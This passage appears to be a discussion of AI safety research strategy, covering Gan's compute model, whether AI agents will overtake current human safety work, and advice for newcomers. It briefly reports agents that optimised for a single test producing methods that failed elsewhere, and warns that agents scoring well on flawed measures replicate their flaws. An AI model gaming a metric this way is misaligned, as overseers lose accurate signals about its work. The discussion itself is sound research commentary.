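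The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The scenario is also pessimistic in assuming that, with the same computing, the best models make capability research ten times as fast as at the start but don't speed up safety research at all. Gan discusses the possibility that later safety research is more productive, which would make waiting more attractive.

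Gan's model includes computing power and its productivity, but no researchers. People could still matter a great deal by making each hour of safety computing more useful. If better tests and judgement raised productivity from 0.5 to 0.8 of the assumed value, a pair of promises that no policy could keep at the lower level would become feasible. Anything that raised capability research by the same proportion would make those promises harder to keep.

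### Will AI systems overtake today's work?

Some people conclude that most safety research done now is marginal, because AI systems will do most of the important work in the last years before highly capable AI. The arithmetic supports this view. If the field has always grown by 21% a year, its technical researchers have put in about 3,500 researcher-years so far. AI labour equal to 60,000 researchers would match that in three weeks.

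That calculation uses the additive model, so it applies best to work with a clear score. If someone spends 2027 looking for a slightly better way to reduce sycophancy, agents may well surpass the result within months. The calculation applies much less to the tests and papers that the agents start from. Chen and colleagues found that agents that aimed at only one test produced methods that didn't carry over to others, so the agents' success depended on people having built several good tests. The argument also depends on AI companies giving safety research enough computing power, and on somebody being able to tell whether the results are right.

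Others draw the opposite conclusion, that early human work matters more because it sets the direction and standards for everything AI does later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* treats this as a multiplier, where the understanding people gain today could be worth ten times as much once they direct AI researchers. One reader had found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves, because they could then easily spot a wrong answer. The argument for early human work is close to Ord's case for early course setting, with a much larger workforce to steer.

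There is better evidence that people are needed to set standards than to set direction. The August experiment suggests that agents can find their own direction when they have a good score to aim at, but in both experiments people had to build the score. Wen and colleagues now consider designing such evaluations the main bottleneck in alignment research. But early standards can also do harm, because every agent that tries to score well on a flawed measure will repeat the flaw, and 60,000 agents will do so much faster than 600 people could. A larger field helps here only if some of its members look for faults in the measures the others use.

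Another reader of the forum post suggests choosing work by how hard it will be to automate, and recommends concentrating now on ways to supervise AI researchers, on conceptual and policy questions that AI will be slow to take over, and on problems that a few years' work could make solvable by AI. This seems the most useful advice for a newcomer, although the set of questions that AI is slow to take over may shrink quickly. The advice also favours people who can already judge research over those who still have to learn. A student who starts a three-year doctorate at the end of 2026 will finish 21 months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.
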